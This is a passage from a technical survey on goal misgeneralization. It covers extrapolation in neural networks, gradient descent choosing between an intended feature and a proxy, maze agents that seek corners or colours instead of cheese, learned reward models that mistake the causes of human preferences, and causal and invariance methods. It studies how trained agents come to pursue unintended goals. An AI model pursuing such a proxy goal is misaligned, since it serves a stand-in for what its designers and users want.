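RLHF usually penalizes departures from a reference model, with strength $\beta$. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) bounds how far apart the best policies for two reward functions can be under this penalty. If the rewards differ by at most $\Delta$, the coverage coefficient between the policies is at most $e^{2\Delta/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$, this bound is about 7 for $\Delta=0.1$ and about 22,000 for $\Delta=0.5$. The penalty keeps the coefficient finite, but a bound as large as 22,000 is of no practical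 use.

Coverage also limits later training. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that further training, or choosing the best of $N$ responses, succeeds only if the pre-trained model already gives enough probability to good responses. If a good response has probability 0.01, a hundred attempts will include at least one about 63% of the time. If its probability is one in a million, that falls to about 0.01%. This condition concerns only capability, since a reward that favours a proxy could still select a bad response even when the hundred include a good one.

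### Errors and goals

The bounds provide little information about which goal a system has, because they concern only how often it gives the wrong answer, with all wrong answers counted equally. A mouse that freezes whenever the cheese is out of the corner is incompetent, whereas the corner-seeker has a wrong goal, but the freezing mouse can have the same training error of 0 and deployment error of 1. If it replaced the corner-seeker in the class, the three terms would still be 0, 1 and 0.

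A small change in performance also doesn't show that a policy is good. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026), which concerns models trained on images and text with automatically checked answers, proves that a policy's average reward changes by at most the range of rewards times the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of cases. The paper also notes that this result does not bound regret. For example, a mouse that never moves gets a reward of 0 before and after the shift, so it satisfies the bound.

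A low bound would still be valuable, because it would limit the rate of failure whatever the mouse was seeking. Such a bound is hard to obtain for large networks because the hypothesis class includes every function the network could represent. Many of these functions fit the training data but differ elsewhere, so the worst-case divergence is likely to be close to its maximum. How a trained network behaves outside the support depends on which of these functions training selects. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) describes existing domain adaptation theory as insufficient for analysing the errors of pre-trained models.

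Because $\varepsilon_T(h,h')$ can compare a policy with any hypothesis, including a proxy, it offers one way to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. A mouse that runs to the corner has a deployment error of 0 relative to the corner-seeker, while the mouse that freezes still has an error of 1. The designer has to think of the corner as a possible goal before making this comparison.

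## How networks extrapolate and which goal training selects

Training reaches only some of the functions that a network could represent. Gradient descent starts from particular weights and repeatedly moves them in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. This favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, which affects what the network does outside the training support.

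### Straight lines beyond the data

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, analysed networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A network of such units computes a function made of linear pieces, so along any ray from the origin its output must eventually follow a straight line. Xu and colleagues prove how quickly this happens after training. For a direction $v$ and any further step $h>0$,

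$$\frac{f((t+h)v)-f(tv)}{h}\to\beta_v\quad\text{as }t\to\infty$$

The slope comes within $\epsilon$ of its final value $\beta_v$ at a distance proportional to $1/\epsilon$.

The proof assumes a two-layer network, squared error and the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. In this regime the network is infinitely wide, its random starting weights have a particular scale, and the training steps are infinitely small. Training is then equivalent to kernel regression, which predicts the output for a new case from a fixed measure of its similarity to the training cases. In experiments, finite networks behaved in much the same way. Outside the training range, a straight line always explained more than 99% of the variation in their predictions along a ray, so they failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

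Under the same assumptions, a network extrapolates a linear function correctly, given enough data, if the training support contains a connected region that extends in every direction from the origin. Linear regression needs much less coverage. If the target is $y=x$, a single example at $x=1$ determines the slope of a line through the origin. But a ReLU network could also output $x$ for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so it needs examples on both sides. Xu and colleagues found large errors when they held one input constant in training or kept some inputs to one sign. They suggest that spurious correlations do harm for the same reason, since a collection of photographs that shows camels only in deserts has no examples in some directions.

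The straight lines depend on the type of unit. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes an experiment with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The trained network's output diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit approaches a straight line on one side and zero on the other.

### New combinations of familiar features

A maze with the cheese in a new place contains the same walls, corners and cheese as the training mazes in a new arrangement, so it isn't far out along a ray. In *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, Dong and Ma (2022) prove a result for this kind of shift. They assume that each feature, or group of features, has a similar distribution in training and deployment, although the combinations may be very different. The model must be a sum of separate functions of these features, $f(x)=\sum_i f_i(x_i)$, and the features'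 covariance must be well-conditioned, which roughly means that no feature is nearly a linear combination of the others.

For example, suppose an object's value is a number for its colour plus a number for its shape. Training consists of yellow lines worth 1, yellow gems worth 0.7 and red lines worth 0.4, all equally common. A red gem must then be worth $0.7+0.4-1=0.1$. If deployment consists of two thirds yellow lines and one third red gems, each colour and each shape is as common as in training. The density ratio is infinite because training contained no red gems, but the additive model still predicts their value correctly. If training had consisted only of yellow lines and red gems, the data would not have determined the value of a red line or a yellow gem.

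Dong and Ma call their assumptions stylized and note that even two-layer networks have no guarantee outside the support of the training data without some assumption about the shift. Their guarantee also covers only average performance on the new distribution, as *Engression* (2023) points out, so the model could still be badly wrong about a rare combination.

Later work shows that some models behave additively on new combinations whether or not the task is additive. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) studies kernel models in which the similarity of two cases depends only on how many components they share. Such a model can learn any training set, but given a new pair of familiar components, it can only add a value for one to a value for the other. It therefore can't infer that A matches C after learning that A matches B and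 B matches C.

Even when the task is addition, the model may underestimate the answer. It learns part of each training answer as specific to that pair, and that part is missing for a new pair. In one example, the components stand for the numbers from −4 to 4, and every training pair includes a zero. With a representation that encodes pairs fairly strongly, the model outputs two thirds of the correct sum, so it gives 4 for 3 + 3. Image networks trained on similar tasks also compressed their outputs.

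### Drift towards a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as images or texts became less like the training data, a network's predictions often tended towards a constant. This constant was usually close to the best guess the model could make without seeing the input. If outputs instead grew in a straight line, a classifier could become extremely confident far from its training data. The researchers observed the tendency towards a constant on eight datasets, with three loss functions and with both convolutional networks and transformers. Adversarial inputs, which are designed to mislead the network, were an exception.

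"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" proposes that training aligns each layer's weights with a few directions that the training inputs occupy. Unfamiliar inputs match those directions less well, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on constants stored in the network. The paper proves a version of this for deep ReLU networks under simplifying assumptions.

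This is consistent with the result for rays, which applies to inputs that grow in a fixed direction. The drift applies to high-dimensional inputs of ordinary size that look increasingly unfamiliar. In a ReLU network without bias terms, for example, doubling the input exactly doubles the output, but replacing the input with an unfamiliar one of the same size can still make the output shrink.

Whether the drift is safe depends on what the network predicts. Kang and colleagues gave a model a reward of 1 for naming the correct class out of ten, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Naming a class without seeing the image earns $0.1\times1-0.9\times4=-3.5$ on average. A network trained to predict these rewards therefore abstained more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right answer in its training data.

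The same drift could make a mouse look as if it had a proxy goal. Suppose a network learns to imitate a mouse whose cheese is always in the top-left corner. Most of the moves it copies are up or left. If it reverted to that mixture of moves in unfamiliar mazes, it would drift towards the corner without representing the corner as a goal. Putting a wall in its way would help distinguish this from competent corner-seeking. Kang and colleagues left tasks with many steps to future work.

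### Choosing between two features

The important case for goal misgeneralization is when the intended goal and a proxy both fit the training data, so the network can rely on either or a mixture. A linear model with two features is enough to show how gradient descent determines how much the network relies on each.

Suppose the intended feature is 1 and the proxy 2 whenever the label is 1, and that both signs are reversed when the label is −1. The model outputs $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, which matches every label if

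$$w_1+2w_2=1$$

The weights $(1,0)$ use only the intended feature, and the weights $(0,\tfrac12)$ use only the proxy. Infinitely many mixtures also fit.

If both weights start at zero, each step of gradient descent on the squared error adds a multiple of $(1,2)$ to them, because every training input is $(1,2)$ or $(-1,-2)$. The second weight therefore stays twice as large as the first, and training converges to $(\tfrac15,\tfrac25)$. This is the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. That sum is 1/5, compared with 1/4 for the proxy alone and 1 for the intended feature alone.

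If the proxy flips, a case with label 1 has features 1 and −2. The output is then $\tfrac15-\tfrac45=-\tfrac35$, so the model follows the proxy, but only because the proxy is the larger number. If the proxy had been ½ instead of 2, the output after the flip would have been $+0.6$.

The starting weights matter too. If the intended feature starts with a weight of ½ and the proxy with 0, training ends at $(0.6,0.2)$, and the output after the flip is $0.6-0.4=0.2$. In this example, if the proxy starts at 0, any starting weight above 3/8 on the intended feature is enough for the output after the flip to have the sign of the intended feature. Gradient descent therefore selects among solutions that fit the training data perfectly, and the selection depends on how the features are scaled and where training begins.

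Adding some training cases with the proxy flipped makes $(1,0)$ the only exact solution. But if only 1% of cases are flipped, the weights first move quickly to about $(0.20,0.40)$, which removes 97% of the initial squared error, and then approach $(1,0)$ about 156 times more slowly. A run that stops early ends up following the proxy, even though the data identify the intended rule. Stopping early is therefore one way to get the kind of near-optimal policy that Theorem 1 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues allows.

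### Margins, simplicity and starvation

Classifiers usually train on a loss such as the logistic loss, which never reaches zero. Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018 that when a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, its weights therefore keep growing, but their direction approaches the maximum-margin solution, the boundary farthest from the nearest training cases. In the two-feature example, a boundary based only on the intended feature is at distance 1 from every case, and one based only on the proxy is at distance 2. Weights in the ratio 1 to 2 give the largest distance, $\sqrt5\approx2.24$. The classifier therefore ends up with the same mixture as before and makes the same mistake when the proxy flips.

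Both features in that example are equally simple, and training favors the proxy because it is larger. Simplicity bias is the separate tendency to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the labels, even when a more complicated one would be more reliable. Harshay Shah and colleagues studied it in a 2020 paper on neural networks.

An experiment by Lippl and Stachenfeld shows how a network can learn a simple shortcut instead of the intended rule. Each case has a context and two features, each belonging to category 1 or 2. In context A, the correct answer is the first feature's category, and in context B, it is the second's. The hardest version leaves out every case in which the first feature belongs to category 2 and the second to category 1.

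| First feature, second feature | Answer in context A | Answer in context B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 1 (left out of training) | 2 | 1 |

The rule "answer 1 in context A and 2 in context B" is right for two thirds of the training cases and wrong for all the combinations missing from training. Some kernel models learned this shortcut, memorized the exceptions, and scored 0% on the missing combinations. Other kernel models, which differed only in how strongly they represented pairs of components, scored 100%. Convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers all did worse than chance on the missing combinations, but better than chance when training left out fewer combinations.

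Learning one feature can also slow the learning of others, an effect called gradient starvation (Pezeshki et al., 2021). An easily learned feature reduces the error, which leaves little gradient for learning anything else. In the two-feature example with the logistic loss, each update is proportional to $1/(1+e^m)$, where $m$ is the model's score for the correct label. When the weights reach $(1,2)$, the score is 5 and this factor is about 0.007. Without the proxy, a weight of 1 on the intended feature would give a score of 1 and a factor of 0.27, so that weight would grow about 40 times faster.

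### Predicting goals from training history

Brown and Young apply similar reasoning to their maze agents, which trained on either one goal or two goals in turn. Each stage lasted 3 million steps, in 8-by-8 mazes with one goal object, such as a red cross. Adding agents that also saw an irrelevant "distractor" object in training brought the total from 108 to 298. The paper reports 190 training pipelines, which matches the number of added agents.

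The 276 test mazes covered every pair of 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that had never been training goals. The paper's appendix reports that scores fitted to each agent's own choices predicted those choices with 89.73% accuracy, averaged over all agents and excluding near-ties. This figure measures how consistent each agent's choices were and uses no information about its training.

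Their second method, latent policy gradients, does predict choices from training. It gives an object with features $\phi$ the value $v=\phi\cdot Sw$. The latent variables $w$ change during training, while the saliency matrix $S$ describes how easily the network learns each feature and how much it confuses one with another. If the goal is the only object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability $\Pi=e^v/(1+e^v)$. Simulated training adjusts $w$ to increase

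$$J=\Pi+\tau h(\Pi)$$

where $h$ is the entropy of the outcome, which is greatest when success and failure are equally likely. The constant $\tau$ therefore controls how far the agent falls short of certain success. The gradient is

$$\nabla_wJ=(1-\tau v)\,\Pi(1-\Pi)\,S^{\top}\phi$$

It reaches zero when $v=1/\tau$. If a stage of training starts from $w_0$ and runs to convergence, it ends at

$$w=w_0+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot Sw_0}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi\rVert^2}\,S^{\top}\phi$$

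This is the smallest change to $w$ that gives the new goal its required value. Training also made the smallest change to the two-feature model's weights that fitted the data.

Suppose that $S$ is the identity matrix and $1/\tau=1$. An agent that starts from zero and trains on a red diamond ends up with a value of 0.5 each for red and diamonds. If it then trains on a red cross, the object already has a value of 0.5 because it is red, so training adds only 0.25 each to red and crosses. The final values are 0.75 for red, 0.5 for diamonds and 0.25 for crosses. Without the first stage, red and crosses would each have a value of 0.5.

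Brown and Young observed each of these effects in their agents. Features of the first goal kept their value after the second stage, features that the two goals shared became stronger, and the new feature in the second goal gained less value than it would have otherwise. Reversing the order could change the result considerably, but only when the goals shared a feature. The same is true in the simplified model, where training on a blue diamond and a red cross, which share no feature, leaves all four features at 0.5 in either order.

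Features differed greatly in their influence in the fitted matrix. Crosses had the strongest, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had one of the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to other red objects, whereas an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

Brown and Young tested the method by measuring the divergence between predicted and observed choices, counting "reached neither object" as a possible outcome. Lower divergence means better predictions.

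| Prediction method | All agents | Two-stage agents, using a fit to one-stage agents | Agents with distractors, using a fit to agents without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Same, but ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Same, but using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |
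| Separate scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 | – | – |

The last row shows the best result that any method with one fixed score per object could achieve. Latent policy gradients closed almost 80% of the gap between equal probabilities and this limit, using 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. The method correctly predicted which object was more popular in 87.7% of pairs that weren't near-ties, or 79.0% when the comparison left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

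The last two columns are the most impressive, because the method predicted the results of kinds of training it was not fitted to. Ignoring the first stage made the predictions much worse, which is strong evidence that earlier goals matter, but the evidence that their order matters is weaker, because ignoring the order made little difference overall. Each pipeline had only one random seed, so the experiment can't show how much an agent's preferences would vary if the same training were repeated.

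### When the seed decides

An earlier study, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured that variation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents to investigate why Langosco and colleagues' agent had preferred a yellow gem to a red line. They noticed that shrinking the original images had made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They therefore built a simpler 5-by-5 maze with clearer objects, and their first agent there also chose the gem.

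They then trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. Most of the agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when choosing between a yellow gem and a green line, many chose the line, while others chose the gem.

The researchers attribute the agents' choices to color channels, although a human observer might conclude that some of the agents were choosing by shape. A computer image stores separate amounts of red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. An agent that relied on green would go to a green line, and one that relied on red would go to the gem. In mazes with a black background, the agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line, and many showed no strong preference.

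The agents' preference between those two lines explained 56% of the variation in how often they chose the yellow gem over a red line, so the channels account for much, but not all, of the behaviour. One agent preferred green lines to red lines and red lines to yellow gems, which would fit a preference for lines combined with a weaker preference for green.

These results make it harder to choose candidate goals. An observer who lists only "yellow" and "line" leaves out "whatever is bright in the green channel", which may predict an agent's choices better than either. Rare outcomes are also easy to miss. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable, so a developer who trained ten agents would have had about a 2% chance of getting one like it.

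### From small models to large networks

Some of these results have held up outside the settings they were derived in. ReLU networks extrapolate linearly even at finite width, and the shortcuts that kernel models learn also appear in image networks. But Lippl and Stachenfeld gave no quantitative bounds for deep networks and did not test large language models. Training a kernel model only adjusts the weights on fixed features, whereas training a deep network can also change the features, so a proxy that is prominent at the start of training may not stay prominent.

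Whether training reaches the minimum-norm solution also depends on the optimizer. An idealized version of Adam would move both weights in the two-feature example by the same amount at each step. It would reach $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$, and the output after the flip would be $-\tfrac13$ instead of $-\tfrac35$. With other features, the two methods could lead to different goals. The length of training matters too. Brown and Young cite work suggesting that much longer training might make early goals and prominent features less important.

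The most plausible application to large networks is fine-tuning, the further training of a model already trained on a great deal of data. Lippl and Stachenfeld note that kernel models describe fine-tuning accurately under certain conditions. When a linear model is fine-tuned, gradient descent finds the solution closest to the starting weights, which need not be the one with the smallest weights. What the model learned earlier would therefore influence which of several equally good goals it acquires, as it did in the mazes. This is a reason to expect earlier training to matter in language models, but it doesn't show which goal they would acquire.

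To predict that, a developer would need to list the features that distinguish the possible goals and estimate how strongly the network responds to each. Brown and Young could design their objects from a few colours and shapes and measure the preferences of hundreds of agents. For a language model, the relevant features may be much harder to list, and training hundreds of copies of the largest models would be far too expensive.

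## Causal structure and data from interventions

When the cheese is always in the corner during training, a network's inductive bias determines whether it relies on the cheese or the corner. A designer can intervene to separate the two by moving the cheese and changing nothing else. Causal inference studies what can be learned from interventions but not from observation alone. It also includes theorems about how much causal knowledge an agent needs to cope with a changed environment.

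### Structural causal models

A structural causal model describes how observed variables get their values. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it as consisting of background variables determined outside the model, a probability distribution over them, and one function for each observed variable. The function computes the variable's value from background variables and other observed variables. The intervention $do(X=x)$ replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves the other functions unchanged.

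In one of their examples, doctors give a drug to most patients with high blood pressure and to few patients without it. Only people with a natural resistance to the disease have high blood pressure, and the drug helps them but harms everyone else. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if an official gave the drug to everyone, only 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would. The first two figures are observational probabilities, $P(Y\mid X)$, and the last two are interventional probabilities, $P(Y\mid do(X))$.

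These are the two lower levels of Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy. The top level concerns counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who died without the drug would have survived with it. The causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one level leaves some questions at the next level up unanswered. For observation and intervention, this is true of every model, because Bareinboim and colleagues can always construct another model with the same observational probabilities but different effects of interventions.

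They give an example with two fair coins, where $X$ records whether a patient takes a treatment and $Y$ whether the patient recovers. In model A, the first coin determines $X$ and the second determines $Y$. In model B, patients take the treatment if the coins match. They recover if the first coin is heads. They also recover if they take the treatment when the first coin is tails and the second is heads, but this never happens without an intervention, because the coins don't match. Both models give each combination of $X$ and $Y$ a probability of 1/4. But if everyone were made to take the treatment, half would recover in model A and three quarters in model B.

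Every combination occurs often, so this limit is different from a gap in the training support. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows that, in one family of models, answering interventional questions requires extra information even after unlimited observation. The number of extra bits grows in proportion to $n^2$, where $n$ is the size of the model. An analyst who already knows part of the causal structure, for example that nothing affects both the treatment and the recovery, can still often work out the effect of an intervention from observations.

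### What causes the reward

In the maze, let $K$ be the square with the cheese, $M$ the square where the mouse ends up and $R$ the reward. Two mechanisms could produce the reward:

$$R=\mathbb 1[M=K]\qquad\text{or}\qquad R=\mathbb 1[M=\text{corner}]$$

If $K$ is always the corner, a reward function for reaching the corner and one for reaching $K$ give the same reward wherever the mouse goes. After the intervention $do(K=k)$, where $k$ is some other square, they give different rewards at both the corner and $k$.

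A reinforcement learner chooses its own actions, so it can intervene as well as observe. The mouse can learn that going to the corner causes the reward by going elsewhere and getting nothing. But it can intervene only on $M$. As long as it can't move the cheese, it can't learn whether going to the corner is rewarded because of the location or because the cheese is there.

If a random generator places the cheese independently of everything else, observing many mazes is as good as intervening by hand. Problems remain if the generator also changes something else whenever it moves the cheese, such as the colour of the walls.

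### Predictions that stay the same

Experimenters often have data from several settings without knowing exactly how the settings differ. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use such data to find the causes of a variable $Y$. They rely on the fact that if a model predicts $Y$ from its direct causes, it continues to work when something changes the other variables, provided that the mechanism producing $Y$ stays the same. The method has three steps:

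1. For each subset of the possible predictors, fit a model of $Y$ in every environment.
2. Reject the subset if a statistical test shows that the relationship between the predictors and $Y$ differs between environments.
3. Report the variables that appear in every surviving subset.

The true set of causes is retained with high probability, say 95%. When it is, every variable reported in the last step must be a true cause.

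For example, suppose that $X_1$ has unit variance, $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus unit noise, and $X_2$ equals $cY$ plus unit noise. All variables have mean zero. $X_1$ causes $Y$ and represents the intended feature, while $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$ and represents the proxy. The constant $c$ is 1 in one environment and 2 in the other. The table gives the best linear prediction of $Y$ in each environment, with its mean squared error.

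| Predictors | Environment with $c=1$ | Environment with $c=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (error 2) | 0 (error 2) |
| $X_1$ | $X_1$ (error 1) | $X_1$ (error 1) |
| $X_2$ | $\tfrac23X_2$ (error 0.67) | $\tfrac49X_2$ (error 0.22) |
| Both | $\tfrac12X_1+\tfrac12X_2$ (error 0.5) | $\tfrac15X_1+\tfrac25X_2$ (error 0.2) |

The slope on $X_1$ is 1 in both environments, but the slope on $X_2$ falls from 2/3 to 4/9. The method therefore rejects both subsets that contain $X_2$, even though they predict $Y$ better. Ordinary least squares on the pooled data gives $0.4X_1+0.4X_2$, with an average error of 0.4. But if $c$ is −1 in deployment, the error of this fit rises to 3.12, while the error from predicting with $X_1$ alone is still 1.

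With only these two environments, the method would still report nothing. $Y$ has the same distribution in both, so the empty set also survives, and no variable belongs to every surviving subset. In a third environment where $X_1$ has a variance of 4 and $c$ is 2, the variance of $Y$ would be 5 instead of 2. Adding this environment would rule out the empty set, and the method would report $X_1$. Showing that the proxy is unreliable is therefore not enough to show that the intended feature is a cause.

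### Invariant risk minimization

Testing subsets requires a list of meaningful variables. An image of a maze consists of thousands of pixels, none of which means "cheese". Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) in 2019 to learn the variables as well. IRM looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input such that the same final layer $\beta$ is optimal in every training environment. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, write the objective as

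$$\min_{\Phi,\beta}\ \frac1{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal E}\mathcal R^e(\Phi,\beta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \beta\in\arg\min_{\beta'}\mathcal R^e(\Phi,\beta')\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal E$$

where $\mathcal R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. This is hard to solve, so practical versions replace the constraint with a penalty, $\lambda\lVert\nabla_\beta\mathcal R^e(\Phi,\beta)\rVert^2$, which is zero when no small change to the final layer would help in that environment.

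In the example, $\Phi=X_1$ meets the constraint, because the best final weight is 1 in both environments, and $\Phi=X_2$ fails it. But IRM also allows combinations of variables, and $\Phi=X_1-X_2$ meets the constraint too, with a best weight of $-\tfrac12$ in both environments. Its errors are 1.5 and 0.5, so its average error is 1, the same as for $X_1$. The objective therefore scores the two representations equally, although the second has an error of 6.5 when $c$ is −1. The third environment would rule out $X_1-X_2$, because its best weight there is $-\tfrac23$.

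Rosenfeld and colleagues analysed how many environments IRM needs. In their model, each case has a label of 1 or −1 and two kinds of features. Invariant features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, while the $d_e$ environmental features have averages that vary between environments. The learner sees a mixture of all the features and has unlimited data from $E$ environments.

If the mixture is linear, then under mild conditions the best invariant predictor is the solution to invariant risk minimization (IRM) if and only if the number of training environments, $E$, exceeds the number of environmental features, $d_e$. Otherwise, some combination of environmental features looks invariant and lowers the training loss. Suppose there are two environments and two environmental features, each with unit variance. For cases labelled 1, the features average 1 and 2 in one environment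 and 2 and 1 in the other. Their sum averages 3 in both, so its optimal weight is the same in both. In a new environment where the averages are −1 and −2, the sum indicates the wrong label.

An earlier condition from Arjovsky and colleagues requires more environments than the new theorem. With two invariant and eight environmental features, it requires 13 instead of nine. Neither number applies to every problem. In the regression example above, two environments were not enough even for one environmental feature. A network that processes images could have thousands of environmental features.

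Adding more environments doesn't solve the problem when the mixture is nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features for inputs close to the training environments and all the features for other inputs. With 100 environmental features and one definition of "close", the predictor differs from the ideal one on at most about four in a million training cases, so the IRM penalty is almost zero. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves almost entirely like an ordinary classifier. If the relation between the environmental features and the label is also reversed there, the predictor can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

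This construction resembles the goal "seek the cheese in these ten thousand mazes and the corner in all others". The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and scores well, but doesn't show that gradient descent would find it. Because the predictor exists, a low IRM penalty can't guarantee good behaviour far from the training environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that if those environments already covered the possible shifts, ordinary training should work just as well. They extend their results to several later alternatives to IRM.

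Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, traced part of the trouble to the practical version of the method. They found that it can miss natural invariances in very simple problems and then generalize worse than ordinary training. The linear version that people use behaves quite differently from the full nonlinear formulation, and small samples worsen the problem. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes a different constraint. On one regression task, its method had a test error of 0.46, equal to an oracle's, while IRM had 0.62 and ordinary training 1.37. Those figures come from the paper's own tests and don't affect the argument about nonlinear mixtures.

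### Causal confusion

A learner can also mistake an effect for a cause when it imitates an expert. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), by de Haan and colleagues, illustrates this with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Suppose that in 98% of moments the driver does the same as in the moment before. A network that brakes whenever the light is on then matches the driver 98% of the time, which may be better than it could do by detecting pedestrians. When the network drives the car, the light is off at the start, so it never brakes and the light never comes on. If the dashboard had been covered during training, the network would have had to use the view of the road to predict when the driver brakes.

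De Haan and colleagues tested this in simple simulated tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the imitator's input. This helped the imitator predict the expert's recorded actions but lowered its performance when it acted for itself. Testing on more recordings of the expert wouldn't have exposed the error, because the correlation between the expert's previous and current actions was just as strong in those.

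To address this problem, de Haan and colleagues first separated the input into distinct features. A mask specifies which features the imitator may use, so ten features give 1,024 possible masks. They trained one network for all the masks, giving it a random mask each time and training it to imitate the expert using only the features left visible. They then used interventions to choose between masks, either by asking the expert what to do in situations where the masks led to different actions, or by letting the imitator act and favouring the masks that earned more reward. In the car example, a few drives would show that masks hiding the light do better. However, they validated the method only in synthetic settings simpler than the real ones they had in mind.

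Later methods reduce the need for interaction but require other information. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) needs only recordings because it assumes that the previous action is the source of confusion. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state instead of consulting the expert or measuring reward. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where the human expert was looking.

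The same confusion can affect a learned reward. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which a model learned a reward function from people's comparisons of pairs of trajectories. Even with many comparisons, the model misidentified the causes of people's preferences. A policy that perfectly optimized this reward would be optimizing a proxy for those preferences.

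### What a robust agent must know

In these examples, ignorance of causes leads to failure after a shift. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a general result of this kind. They consider an agent that makes one decision, knows which shift has occurred, and has regret of at most $\delta$ under a large set of shifts. The shifts are local interventions, which change a variable without reference to the others, and random mixtures of them. They also assume that the decision doesn't affect the environment and that the best decision depends on the environment's probabilities.

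If the regret is zero, for almost all such tasks the agent's policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the utility, including those the agent can't observe. If the regret is small but positive, they determine an approximate model, which may lack weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to $\delta$. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions for any such shift.

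The proof uses the point at which an agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a mouse chooses the left or right room and gets a reward of 1 if the cheese is there. When a lever is up, it sends the cheese left with probability $p$, and otherwise right. To find $p$, an observer sets up a lottery that fixes the lever in the up position with probability $q$ and otherwise puts the cheese directly in the right room. The expected reward is $qp$ in the left room and $1-qp$ in the right, so an optimal mouse that knows the lottery switches rooms when $qp=\tfrac12$. If it switches at $q=0.625$, $p$ must be 0.8. If $p$ is 0.8 but the mouse's regret may be as high as 0.1, it could switch at any $q$ between about 0.56 and 0.69, so the observer's estimate of $p$ could be anywhere between about 0.73 and 0.89.

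The theorem implies that no training method can guarantee low regret under all these shifts if the training data and the learner's assumptions don't determine the relevant causal structure. Richens and Everitt note that rewarding an agent in many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model, but can't make learning one possible if the data don't determine which model is correct.

The theorem makes the demanding assumption that the agent can cope with interventions on every relevant variable. It also does not cover tasks such as the maze, in which each move changes the situation, though Richens and Everitt expect that it extends to them.

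### General agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do study tasks with many steps. They vary the goal instead of the environment. The agent receives an instruction, such as "reach state A, then state B", and its success rate must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible for every instruction with up to $n$ parts. Its policy then determines the probability $P$ of each transition in the environment to within

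$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

An agent that is optimal for instructions with up to 51 parts reveals a transition probability of 0.5 to within 0.1. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most about 0.14.

The observer estimates each transition probability by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, the agent can aim for an action to succeed at most 20 times in 50 attempts or more than 20 times, and its first move commits it to one of them. The observer raises the threshold until the agent changes its choice, which shows roughly how often the action succeeds. The method fails for agents that handle only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind reveals nothing about the transition probabilities, because its policy can pick the best action without encoding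 how likely that action is to succeed.

They tested a simplified version of the recovery method on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some instructions, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model was still low and fell as the agents learned to follow longer instructions. The proof covers only fully observed environments. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this line of work to partially observed ones. An agent whose policy encodes a model doesn't necessarily use it for planning.

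An agent needs less causal knowledge to cope with new goals than to cope with new environments. Suppose two features of a state always change together. An agent that knows the probabilities of the next state can plan perfectly without knowing which feature causes the other. It needs to know this only if an intervention changes one of them.

### Beliefs without goals

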